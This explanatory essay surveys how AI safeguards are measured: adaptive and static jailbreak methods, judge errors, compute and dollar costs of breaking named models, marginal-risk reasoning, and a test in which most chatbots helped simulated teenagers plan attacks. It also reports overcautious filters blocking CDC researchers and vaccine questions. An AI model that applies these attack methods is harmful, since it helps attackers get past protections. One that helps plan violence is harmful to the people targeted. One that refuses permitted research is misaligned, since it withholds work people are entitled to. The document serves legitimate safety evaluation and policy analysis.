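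The contest also shows that repeated attempts can overcome a defence that works quite well. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%. If submissions were independent, an attacker would need about 6 attempts for an even chance of success without MELON and about 170 with it. A crowd would easily make 170 attempts, though a lone attacker might well give up first.

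### Whether the tests were fair

A commercial chat service is better protected than any of these 12 setups because it has layers of safeguards and bans accounts. Nasr and colleagues reply that their attacks also got past combinations of filters, and Model Armor is a commercial Google product. But they didn't face bans. Depending on the model and defence, evolutionary search needed a median of 13 to 110 queries to find its first success, so a provider would have to spot the attacker within a few dozen suspicious messages, which some could do.

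Serious breaks were rare in Anthropic's paid testing, which suggests that the best deployed safeguards are also far harder to break than the defences in the table. The 90% figure therefore doesn't apply to products like Anthropic's, but the advice about testing still does, because expert testers found universal jailbreaks in a version that had done well against the paid testers.

Another objection is that the attackers had unrealistic access, because they could see each filter's confidence score and so tell whether they were getting closer to evading it. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't justify this by itself, since knowing how a filter works is different from seeing its scores live. The access is still realistic for a filter that anyone can download, such as PromptGuard, because an attacker can run a copy. The objection has some force for Model Armor, which is proprietary. It is weaker for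 the contest, where participants didn't know which defences they faced, or whether they faced any. But they could watch the model's reasoning and actions as it worked, which many products don't show.

Some researchers justify weaker assumptions as more typical. *AISA* (2026), which presents its own defence, assumes that the attacker doesn't know what defence is in place, and says the most common case is people writing their own prompts or copying ready-made ones from online forums. That may be right about the number of attackers. But somebody had to find the copied prompts first, and once a persistent expert publishes a new jailbreak, people with no skill or patience can use it too. A static test includes only the prompts that were circulating when the tester collected them.

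The 12 defences are also not a complete sample. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because planted instructions would be guaranteed to fail against them in most of the study's scenarios. Adaptive attackers therefore don't defeat every defence, but this design can't stop jailbreaks, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the person giving the model its task.

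### Attacks are hard to automate and to score

Strong adaptive attacks are hard to produce. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that every part of the work is harder with language models than it was with image classifiers. A jailbreak can be any text, so the attacker's options have no natural limit. Text also changes by whole tokens rather than by tiny amounts, which makes gradients a poor guide for finding attacks. They noted that people still found better attacks than programs did.

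The contest results are consistent with this, but both papers date from 2025. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks in their evolutionary search, and much stronger models now exist, so automated attackers have probably improved relative to human ones. If a tester's attacks are weak, a good result for the defence means little, and Nasr and colleagues accept that failing to break a defence in a test of this kind can't prove it robust.

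Scoring is a separate problem. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but with a jailbreak someone has to decide whether the answer is harmful, and researchers usually leave this to another language model, called a judge. Rando and colleagues list several ways this can go wrong. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attack may fool the judge as well as the model. And if a defence uses the same judge as its own filter, it will get a perfect score, because it blocks every answer the judge would have counted.

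Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes. If the judge recognises a share *t* of real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of failures, then on average

reported success rate = *t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

In one example, two models have the same true success rate, 50%, and a judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each, the measured rate is 60% for one model and 46% for the other. The distortion can be worse when successes are rare. If the true rate is 1%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be 5.9%, and about 85% of the successes it counts will be false.

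Some judges in use often mark answers as jailbreaks when they are not. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight scoring methods and found two that were right about 80% of the time overall, but only about 53% of the answers they marked as jailbreaks were correctly labeled. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which used small models, concluded that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

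Other errors come from small samples and technical details. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 42% to 58%. They also ran one attack on one model with several reasonable settings and got success rates from 71% to 85%. To make results easier to interpret, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports both how often a model gives unsafe answers to the plain requests and how often attacks on it succeed.

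All this is a good reason to distrust small differences between published success rates, but it does much less to explain a jump from near zero to above 90%. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, after finding that one of their automated attackers had earned high scores against StruQ with inputs that revealed nothing about the defence. For eight of the 12 defences, success meant that the model had taken an action, such as sending an email, which software can usually verify without judging text.

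It is harder to settle how large a budget the attacker should have. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in 24 hours doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does. That is true, but no safeguard on a language model has ever met the cryptographic standard. If a test measures only whether a sufficiently determined attacker can win, nearly all safeguards will fail it, even though some take much longer to break than others.

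## The view that safeguards should be judged by the cost of breaking them

If nearly every safeguard fails against a determined enough attacker, it may be more useful to ask how much time and money an attacker needs to break it. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, rates burglar-resistant safes in a similar way, by how many minutes they withstand experts with tools. A safe only needs to take longer to open than the guards take to arrive, or to cost more to open than its contents are worth.

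On this view, a language model's safeguards succeed if the cheapest way past them costs more than the harmful help is worth to the attacker, or more than the attacker has. A fraudster who expects to make $500 from a jailbreak won't pay $1,000 for it, however rich they are. Someone who would pay anything for the same jailbreak but can raise only $200 won't get it either.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers should aim to make attacks require more resources than realistic attackers can spend, rather than make them impossible. They borrow from cryptography the idea of a work factor, which is the effort needed to break a defence. Guessing a 128-bit key takes 2¹²⁷ guesses on average, or about five trillion years at a billion billion guesses a second. Adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. Developers of language models have no comparable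 setting to adjust, and they can't use a safeguard's design to calculate the resources a jailbreak requires, so somebody has to attack the model and record what it took.

### Counting operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured cost in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Running time and money depend on the graphics card and how well somebody has set it up, but the number of operations doesn't. A model with *N* parameters needs roughly 2*NL* operations to read or write *L* tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters and an answer of 250 tokens, that is 3.5 trillion operations, or 3.5 TFLOPs. (The abbreviation often means operations per second, but here it is a plain count.)

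The cost of one try depends on the attack:

- The template attack puts the harmful request into a ready-made disguise, chosen at random from eight. The count includes the target's answer and the work of a judge with 8 billion parameters.
- The rewriting attack adds the work of another language model, which rewords the request after each failure.
- The gradient attack, which uses the target's parameters to compute odd strings of characters, tests 128 candidate strings on every try. Including the gradient calculation, this comes to about 131 passes through the target. With 100 tokens per pass and 7 billion parameters, that is more than 180 TFLOPs before the target has answered.

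The researchers ran each attack on 200 harmful requests, trying each request up to ten times and stopping at the first success. For each limit on the number of tries, they calculated the share of requests that had succeeded and the average computing used per request. Plotting success against computing gives a "risk-compute curve".

Suppose an attacker has 100 requests and each try uses 10 TFLOPs. If 30 requests succeed on the first try, the attacker has used an average of 10 TFLOPs per request for a success rate of 30%. Only the other 70 need a second try, which raises the average to 17 TFLOPs per request. If 20 of those succeed, the success rate reaches 50%. The compute needed for 50% success, one of the study's two summary measures, is therefore 17 TFLOPs per request.

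When an attack doesn't reach 50% within ten tries, the researchers record its cost as infinite. Their other measure, the risk an attacker gains per unit of computing, can still be used to compare such attacks. On one version of Tulu 3, an open-weight model, neither the rewriting attack nor the gradient attack reached 50%, but the rewriting attack was about seven times as efficient.

### The cheapest attack sets the price

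Qwen2.5 is a family of open-weight models in several sizes. This table gives the TFLOPs each attack needed to reach 50% success, with the success rate after ten tries in brackets.

| Parameters | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

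With the gradient attack, breaking the largest model takes 20 times as much computing as breaking the smallest. But the template attack can break the largest model with about a seventeenth of the computing that the gradient attack needs. The minimum needed to break the largest model is therefore 22.8 TFLOPs, less than three times the minimum for the smallest. If a developer makes the gradient attack harder but leaves the template attack alone, that minimum doesn't change.

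The compute needed for the template attack rises only modestly with model size, partly because the total includes the judge, which is the same size whichever model is under attack. On the smallest model, the judge uses far more compute than the target, and this fixed amount hides much of the growth in the compute needed to query larger models. The published figures are also somewhat inconsistent. At the stated length of the judge's input, one check would take about 30 TFLOPs, more than the 8.2 reported for a whole attack. The success rates are better evidence that size gave little protection, since the template attack still worked on 94% of requests to the largest model.

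Further training can reduce the compute needed to break a model's safeguards. Tulu 3's developers released versions of the model from several stages of its training. After the first stage, in which the model learned from example answers, the template attack needed 52.4 TFLOPs to reach 50% success. After two more stages, it needed 25.7 TFLOPs, and its success rate within ten tries had risen from 50% to 90%. A developer who measured only after the first stage would have overestimated the compute needed to break the final version by a factor of two.

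The average cost of breaking a safeguard can also hide categories of request that cost much less to unlock. On the small model with extra safety training, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that harassment and bullying cost the most to unlock, about five times as much as cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion, which cost the least. The higher cost of unlocking other categories doesn't protect anyone from a person who wants to break into a network.

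All of these prices are tiny. The researchers used an L40S graphics card, which Nvidia rates at roughly 360 trillion operations a second for this kind of arithmetic. At that speed, 22.8 TFLOPs takes about six hundredths of a second. Real runs are much slower, because a card generating text rarely gets near its rated speed. For 200 requests, the template attack took up to an hour of card time, or 18 seconds each, and the gradient attack took up to ten hours, or three minutes each. At a rental price of $1 an hour, those requests would cost at most half a cent and five cents each. Even a hundredfold rise would bring the template attack to only 50 cents per request. Counting operations is a good way to compare attacks on small open-weight models, but at these prices the cost of computing won't deter anyone.

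### A price in dollars

Outsiders usually don't know how many parameters a closed model has, and attackers pay the provider by the token to use it. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, therefore estimated the cost of breaking such models in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe how they attacked the leading models of four companies in June and July 2026.

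The team began with 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 from blocks that tend to work. All of these attacks were static.

The attacks were tested on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that would be hard to pass off as innocent, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half were plainer requests with an obvious harmful purpose. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the goals in any one domain.

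Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so the team tested in three rounds. They first tried each attack on eight goals in a domain and kept it only if it succeeded on at least four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 different goals and ran those that succeeded on at least half of them on all 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
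|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. A random attack on Grok 4.5 had about a 6% chance of being a universal jailbreak, while an attack guided by the expert had a 77% chance. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chance rose from about 2% to 46%. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the expert-guided attacks tended to succeed most often where the random ones did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates. Random search is therefore a reasonable way to find a model's weak areas, though it understates how weak they are.

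Scoring errors probably made the count of universal jailbreaks too low. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judges against 600 answers labelled by people, and found that the judges missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those rates held for every attack, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of goals to score 75%. In biology the judges missed a third of successes, and at that rate even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67%. The miss rate is probably lower for the best jailbreaks, which tend to produce fuller answers, and the expert's attacks did yield ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding none in biology on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

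Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros on Claude and GPT. The human reviewers confirmed no successes in a sample of 200 answers from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### Three prices for one model

FAR.AI got the $58 and $278 figures by dividing what it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The $58 figure is the average cost of an attack that worked in at least one domain, and none of the attacks on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the launch post, incorrectly describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain.

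A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to somebody who stops at the first. This attacker picks an attack at random and tries it on eight requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests, enough to be fairly confident that the attack is universal. Otherwise they move on. The cost is roughly

price per query × queries per attack × attacks tried before one works

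Suppose, as a made-up example, that a query costs 2 cents, 5% of attacks pass a short test of 8 queries, and one attack in 50 is universal. If the attacker runs the remaining 95 queries of the full test only on attacks that pass, each attack takes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 queries. Testing 50 attacks, the average number needed to find a universal one, then costs $12.75. Running the full test on all 50 would cost $103.

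The published estimate of the cost is also higher when the successful attacks resemble one another. This adjustment is debatable, because a person drawing at random from a fixed pool will find one of ten near-copies as quickly as one of ten unrelated attacks. Similarity matters more after someone finds an attack, because a developer can block all ten near-copies with one fix.

The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends heavily on how it is calculated. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, dividing spending by the number of jailbreaks found gives $24. An attacker who screens first and stops at one success pays $206, and one who skips the screening pays $954. These choices hardly affect the ranking of the models, but they change the dollar figures so much that it makes little sense to compare $24 with what a criminal might earn.

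The $14,000 figure should be read with even more care because it comes from a search that found no universal jailbreaks. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true share of universal jailbreaks in the pool is below about 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A random searcher would then need at least 333 attacks on average to find one, if one exists, which Timm and colleagues estimate would cost at least $14,200. They give the same figure for every model and domain in which they found none, including Grok 4.5 in biology. The figure therefore depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. Twice as many failed attacks would roughly double it, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

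FAR.AI describes the gap between the models as more than a hundredfold, but that figure compares an average cost per jailbreak for Grok with a lower bound calculated differently. With the stop-at-one estimate for every model, the median cost across the five domains is $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lower bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were on sale at the same time as the other two, is still 87 times the Grok figure and 36 times the Gemini figure.

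### A minimum for everyone

FAR.AI turned the same attacks into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if neither these jailbreaks nor any combination of them that someone could readily find can reliably get it to help with the five kinds of harm tested. Timm and colleagues don't treat a pass as proof of security, because the standard omits many attacks. A failure is more informative, because other companies already use publicly described defences that stop these attacks.

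The case for holding all models to a common minimum is that attackers can choose which model to use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that someone refused by one model will probably try others, so everyone's security depends on the weakest model within reach. If two models would be equally helpful, the attacker will use the one that is easier to break, and strengthening the other achieves nothing.

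Models usually differ in how helpful they are, so an attacker who weighs costs against gains will choose the one whose help is worth the most after subtracting the cost of unlocking it. Suppose a weaker model's help is worth $300 to a criminal and costs $58 to unlock, while a stronger model's help is worth $20,000 and costs $14,200. The criminal gains $242 from the first and $5,800 from the second, so they will pay for the stronger model even though the weaker one is much cheaper to break. The price needed to deter the criminal also rises with capability, because a more capable model's help is worth more.

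The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating system that considers more than cost. It would grade a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks and its scope, as well as by how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

FAR.AI has continued to test other models. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly and up to 99.4% when they added one short, reusable piece of text.

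OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since the July tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of them, but it reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds instead of the price of a break. For requests about chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 49 attempts at the first model, and 12 at the second, for an even chance of getting a single harmful answer. Finding a universal jailbreak could take far more effort.

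### What the price leaves out

The leaderboard's costs are API credits, the provider's charges for queries, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave. They don't include anybody's time. FAR.AI collected the building blocks, wrote software to combine them, prepared the 360 goals and built the judges. Somebody starting from nothing would have to do some of that work, and at $20 an hour their time would cost more than $58 within three hours. Timm and colleagues accept this, and present the dollar figures as a relative measure for attackers who don't have their tools.

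The same figure may be too high for an expert. Since 77% of the expert-guided attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, a person with that tester's experience would probably succeed on the first or second attack. They would spend very little money, but gaining the experience may have taken years. Davies uses hours of expert time, which reflects more of this effort but varies with the expert.

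Sharing a jailbreak also spreads the cost of finding it. If the finder spends $14,200 on the search and posts the jailbreak on a forum where 1,000 people use it, the search has cost $14.20 per user, and none of the others has paid anything. In May, FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on the new model without any changes (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). Whoever wrote it may have worked hard, but by then everyone else only needed the time to copy it.

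The developer of a hosted model can respond by blocking the published version. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording. The cost per use is therefore

cost of finding the jailbreak ÷ number of uses before the developer blocks it

A developer can raise the cost of breaking a safeguard by making jailbreaks harder to find or by fixing them sooner. If a jailbreak costs $14,200 to find and 1,000 people would use it at a steady rate over its first month, blocking it after three days raises the search cost per use from $14.20 to $142. Developers can't make these changes to copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

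The leaderboard also leaves out adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues call "dynamic". They excluded these attacks because searching against a live model is too expensive to repeat across so many attacks and goals. But they acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. So the omission matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that performed best.

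As with any static test, the high prices are much less certain than the low ones. A single cheaper method would lower the $14,000 figure, and an adaptive attacker might have one. The work of Ehghaghi and colleagues has a similar gap, because they didn't test attacks tailored to a model's defences.

### Attackers who would pay any price

The argument from cost works best for attackers who want money. A fraudster can compare a jailbreak with other ways of making a living and choose something else. A person planning a mass killing may not make that comparison, so the price would have to exceed what they can raise. A price of $14,200, about that of a used car, would stop many people acting alone on impulse but would be unlikely to stop an organised group. To estimate risk from a price, a developer also needs to know how many attackers would pay it. Some developers try to work this out in a safety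 case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.

FAR.AI's estimates leave out the attacker's risk of being caught. A random search through 333 attacks, with eight test requests for each, means sending more than 2,600 requests for help with weapons or break-ins to a company that may be watching for them. Even an attacker who doesn't care about the expense has a strong reason to avoid being identified, because an arrest would end the plan. A provider that monitors accounts well can therefore create a risk for attackers whom no price would deter.

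## The view that added harm from likely attackers is what counts

A jailbreak that costs $58 may do no harm at all if it unlocks only what the attacker could have found with a search engine. Neither the price of breaking a safeguard nor the attack success rate takes this into account. On another view, developers should care most about how much harm a model adds, given the people likely to misuse it, the other tools they have and the defences already in their way. Researchers call this marginal risk:

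marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

The second term is the baseline. People who disagree about a model's marginal risk often have different baselines in mind.

### Six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the view in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, while governments were considering how to regulate open-weight models. Several of the 25 co-authors worked for organisations that release such models, including Meta. Kapoor and colleagues argued that researchers could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. For example, an open-weight model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but so can the internet.

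They proposed six steps for analysing one kind of misuse at a time. One of their examples was automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to find exploitable flaws in other software.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from lone hackers to states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers had long used fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit.
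3. Describe the existing defences. Software owners can run the same tools and fix what they find, and some pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that the models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in automating this work with an open-weight model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because a developer can't easily tell an attacker looking for flaws from an owner doing the same.
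5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to new risk. Language models can improve fuzzers, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep their lead in access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

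Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. The argument's fourth step is its weakest, because attackers who succeed have little reason to explain how they did it.

In contrast, when Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent, they called the marginal risk considerable. People had been able to make such images in Photoshop for years, but now anyone could adapt an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, and people with no expertise could use the result on a laptop. There were already victims, and there was no good way to withdraw the models.

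They also checked seven published studies of misuse against the framework and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of the six could show by itself that open-weight models had added risk, though the researchers pointed out that this doesn't make the studies wrong. The framework itself provides no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of releasing a model, and it can't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

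### Defences outside the model

Two members of the team, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, took the argument further in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argued that a model usually can't determine whether a request is harmful, because the harm depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email, for example, may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. Only the web page behind the link is malicious, and the attacker doesn't need to show it to the model. The model therefore couldn't reliably refuse to write phishing emails without refusing to write emails altogether.

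They made the same point about biology and disinformation. Most of a biological attacker's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work, and a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. None of these people needs a jailbreak, so a test of jailbreaks would miss them.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences against misuse belong downstream, where attackers use what the model has produced. Mail filters and lists of dangerous web addresses already stop a lot of phishing, whether a person or a program wrote it. A bank can also delay an unusual payment, and a laboratory supplier can check who is ordering.

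In a hypothetical example, a gang sends 100,000 phishing emails a month. A mail filter stops 99% of them, and the other 1,000 fool 1% of the people who receive them, or 10 people. With a language model, the gang writes better emails and fools 2% of recipients, or 20 people, so the marginal risk is 10 victims a month. If the model's developer shuts the gang out, but the gang switches to an open-weight model whose emails fool 1.9%, there will still be 19 victims. Improving the mail filter from 99% to 99.5% would halve the number of victims whichever model the gang used.

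Narayanan and Kapoor accept an exception to the argument: models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They had originally listed non-consensual sexual images of adults as another exception, but a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person depicted has consented, so developers have to either refuse all sexual images of adults or allow some abuse. Many developers refuse them all, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is worthwhile because users lose far less without nude images than they would without email.

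They do see more promise in providers reviewing whole accounts after the fact, when there is sometimes evidence of an actual attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made this part of a broader case. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that the right responses to misuse and other risks are very different if AI is an ordinary technology rather than something humanlike. A later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, contrasts nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands, with resilience, which spreads defences across society. The essay argues that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. It warns that if policymakers don't invest heavily in resilience, they may be forced into restrictions that are more onerous and less effective.

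### What expert testers miss

On this view, tests against determined attackers can misdirect effort. Narayanan and Kapoor see little point in using such tests to find out whether someone can misuse a model, because someone always can. They would rather testers build the most capable attacks they can, to give defenders early warning. They think outsiders should do this work, because a developer has little reason to look for a kind of misuse that it can't prevent and would have to acknowledge.

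Who misuses models also matters. The technology blog Educated Guesswork argues that stopping sophisticated users is impractical because they can switch to open-weight models. That leaves unsophisticated users, and 74 hours of expert attacks on a model reveal little about how it responds when an angry teenager asks for help in plain words. If such users greatly outnumber the experts, a developer's model could pass a demanding test and the developer would still not know how much misuse it allows.

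The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online abuse, and CNN tested something closer to the teenager's case in *Killer Apps*, published in March 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026), the researchers posed as two 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland. They used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings of places of worship, and collected 720 responses from ten chatbots. According to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*, two messages suggested that the user might be thinking about violence, and two more asked for practical help, such as a map of a school or a place to buy a weapon. The researchers tried each combination twice and didn't use jailbreaks.

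Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. The table shows the published percentages for five of them. Gizmodo gives the count for Claude, and the other counts are estimates based on the assumption that each chatbot gave 72 responses, as Claude did.

| Chatbot | Outcome | Share | Responses out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped | 100% | 72 |
| Meta AI | Helped | 97% | 70 |
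| ChatGPT | Helped | 61% | 44 |
| Snapchat My AI | Refused | 54% | 39 |
| Claude | Refused | 68% | 49 |

Overall, the ten chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* (2026). Claude was the only one that discouraged it consistently, in 76% of responses. Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters, encouraged violence in seven responses.

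OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading". Google said the researchers, who ran the tests in December 2025, had used a model that no longer powers Gemini. Both companies said their newer models were better, which may be true, but nobody can tell from this test.

By the standards of Kapoor and colleagues, *Killer Apps* is incomplete too. It measured whether chatbots would help, but didn't compare that help with what a teenager could find through a search engine. School maps and the addresses of gun shops are easy to find, so much of the help probably added little. The encouragement is more worrying, because a search engine doesn't tell people to attack someone. A chatbot can also try to talk the user out of an attack, and most of the ten didn't. The researchers reported no matching set of innocent conversations, so a chatbot that refused every question about knives, including a cook's,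 would have got a perfect score.

The test is evidence against the claim that models lack the context to recognise misuse. When asked where to buy knives in Dublin, Claude refused and cited the user's earlier questions about revenge, stabbings and a particular school. Someone who planned ahead could evade this safeguard by asking about the knives in a new conversation, but it is still useful if some of the most likely attackers reveal their intentions.

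### Refusing people who mean no harm

Strict safeguards can also block legitimate work. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They were working with pathogen information during an outbreak of hantavirus, a rare and sometimes fatal infection. This was apparently the May 2026 outbreak on the cruise ship MV Hondius. Experts were already criticising the CDC for not sending scientists to investigate, according to Axios' *Hantavirus response stokes questions about CDC* (2026). The Next Web doesn't say how many researchers were affected or whether the block delayed their work.

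Members of the public seem to have run into the same filters. In a forum thread called *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, one user reported that Claude blocked a question about developing a vaccine but not general questions about the virus. This is only an anecdote, but it is what one would expect from a filter with a wide safety margin.

Even when a filter refuses few requests, most of those it blocks can be harmless, because harmful requests are also rare. Anthropic's original constitutional classifiers raised refusals on a sample of the company's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues later reduced the rate to 0.05%. If 10 requests in a million are harmful and a filter with that lower rate catches them all, it blocks 500 requests, 490 of them harmless.

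The average also doesn't show which users are affected. If one request in 100 is about biology, and the filter refuses only those requests, then it refuses 5% of them. Most users would never notice the filter, but a virologist who sends 20 such requests a day would be refused about once a day.

Strict safeguards in cybersecurity also hinder defenders. Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that startups and independent researchers lose out when developers send cyber-related questions to weaker models.

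Sometimes a developer can't tell whether a refusal was wrongful, even after investigating. Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 because their activity resembled bioweapons research, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The company doesn't know whether they were trying to make a weapon. An estimate of the wrongful refusal rate has to classify such cases as wrongful or not.

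### When the baseline moves

A finding of low marginal risk can go out of date quickly. *How to solve AI biosecurity* gives an example. In December 2024, a review by researchers from several universities and companies concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. By April 2025, OpenAI was warning that its models were close to being able to substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorism. Both could have been right, because OpenAI was forecasting harm rather than measuring it, but anyone relying on the review would have needed a new one within months.

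The 2024 finding on vulnerability detection became outdated even faster. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Mythos is a closed model, and Kapoor and colleagues were writing about open-weight ones. But if open-weight models trail by four to seven months, as AISI estimated for cyber tasks, an open-weight equivalent was due between August and November. It no longer looks safe to assume that better models will leave the balance between attack and defence roughly unchanged. Kapoor and colleagues had said that their conclusion depended on this assumption, and that analysts should reapply the framework as models improved.

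Repeating the analysis for each new model misses the accumulated risk if the baseline includes every model already on the market. Suppose each release adds 10% to the risk left by the one before. After ten releases, the risk is about 2.6 times its original level, although every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had before language models, would show the total increase. The framework lets the analyst choose more than one baseline, but a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer the most recent one, which makes the added risk look smaller.

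### Rare attackers and slow defences

Focusing on likely attackers can also mislead, because they may not cause most of the expected harm. Suppose ordinary misuse causes 1,000 incidents a year, each doing $10,000 of damage, or $10 million in total. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a skilled group uses a model to cause $100 billion of damage, the expected damage from that attack is $100 million a year, ten times as much.

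Marginal risk, properly calculated, includes both common harms and rare ones. Researchers can count phishing victims, but a one-in-1,000 event will usually leave no trace in the data until it happens, so an assessment based on evidence of added harm may miss it. Expert testing provides some information about what a skilled group could do, and experiments that compare people working with and without a model can provide more by measuring uplift directly.

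*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to any blanket rule about where defences belong. It argues that some make sense in the model and others further downstream, and that somebody has to work out which is best in each case. This seems right. Mail filters work well against phishing, and it would be absurd for a model to refuse to write emails. With a dangerous pathogen, a laboratory supplier may be able to stop the attacker, but if it fails, the remaining defences are slow and expensive. It is easier to justify a model refusing some legitimate biologists in that case, though it would help to have a quick way to give the CDC access.

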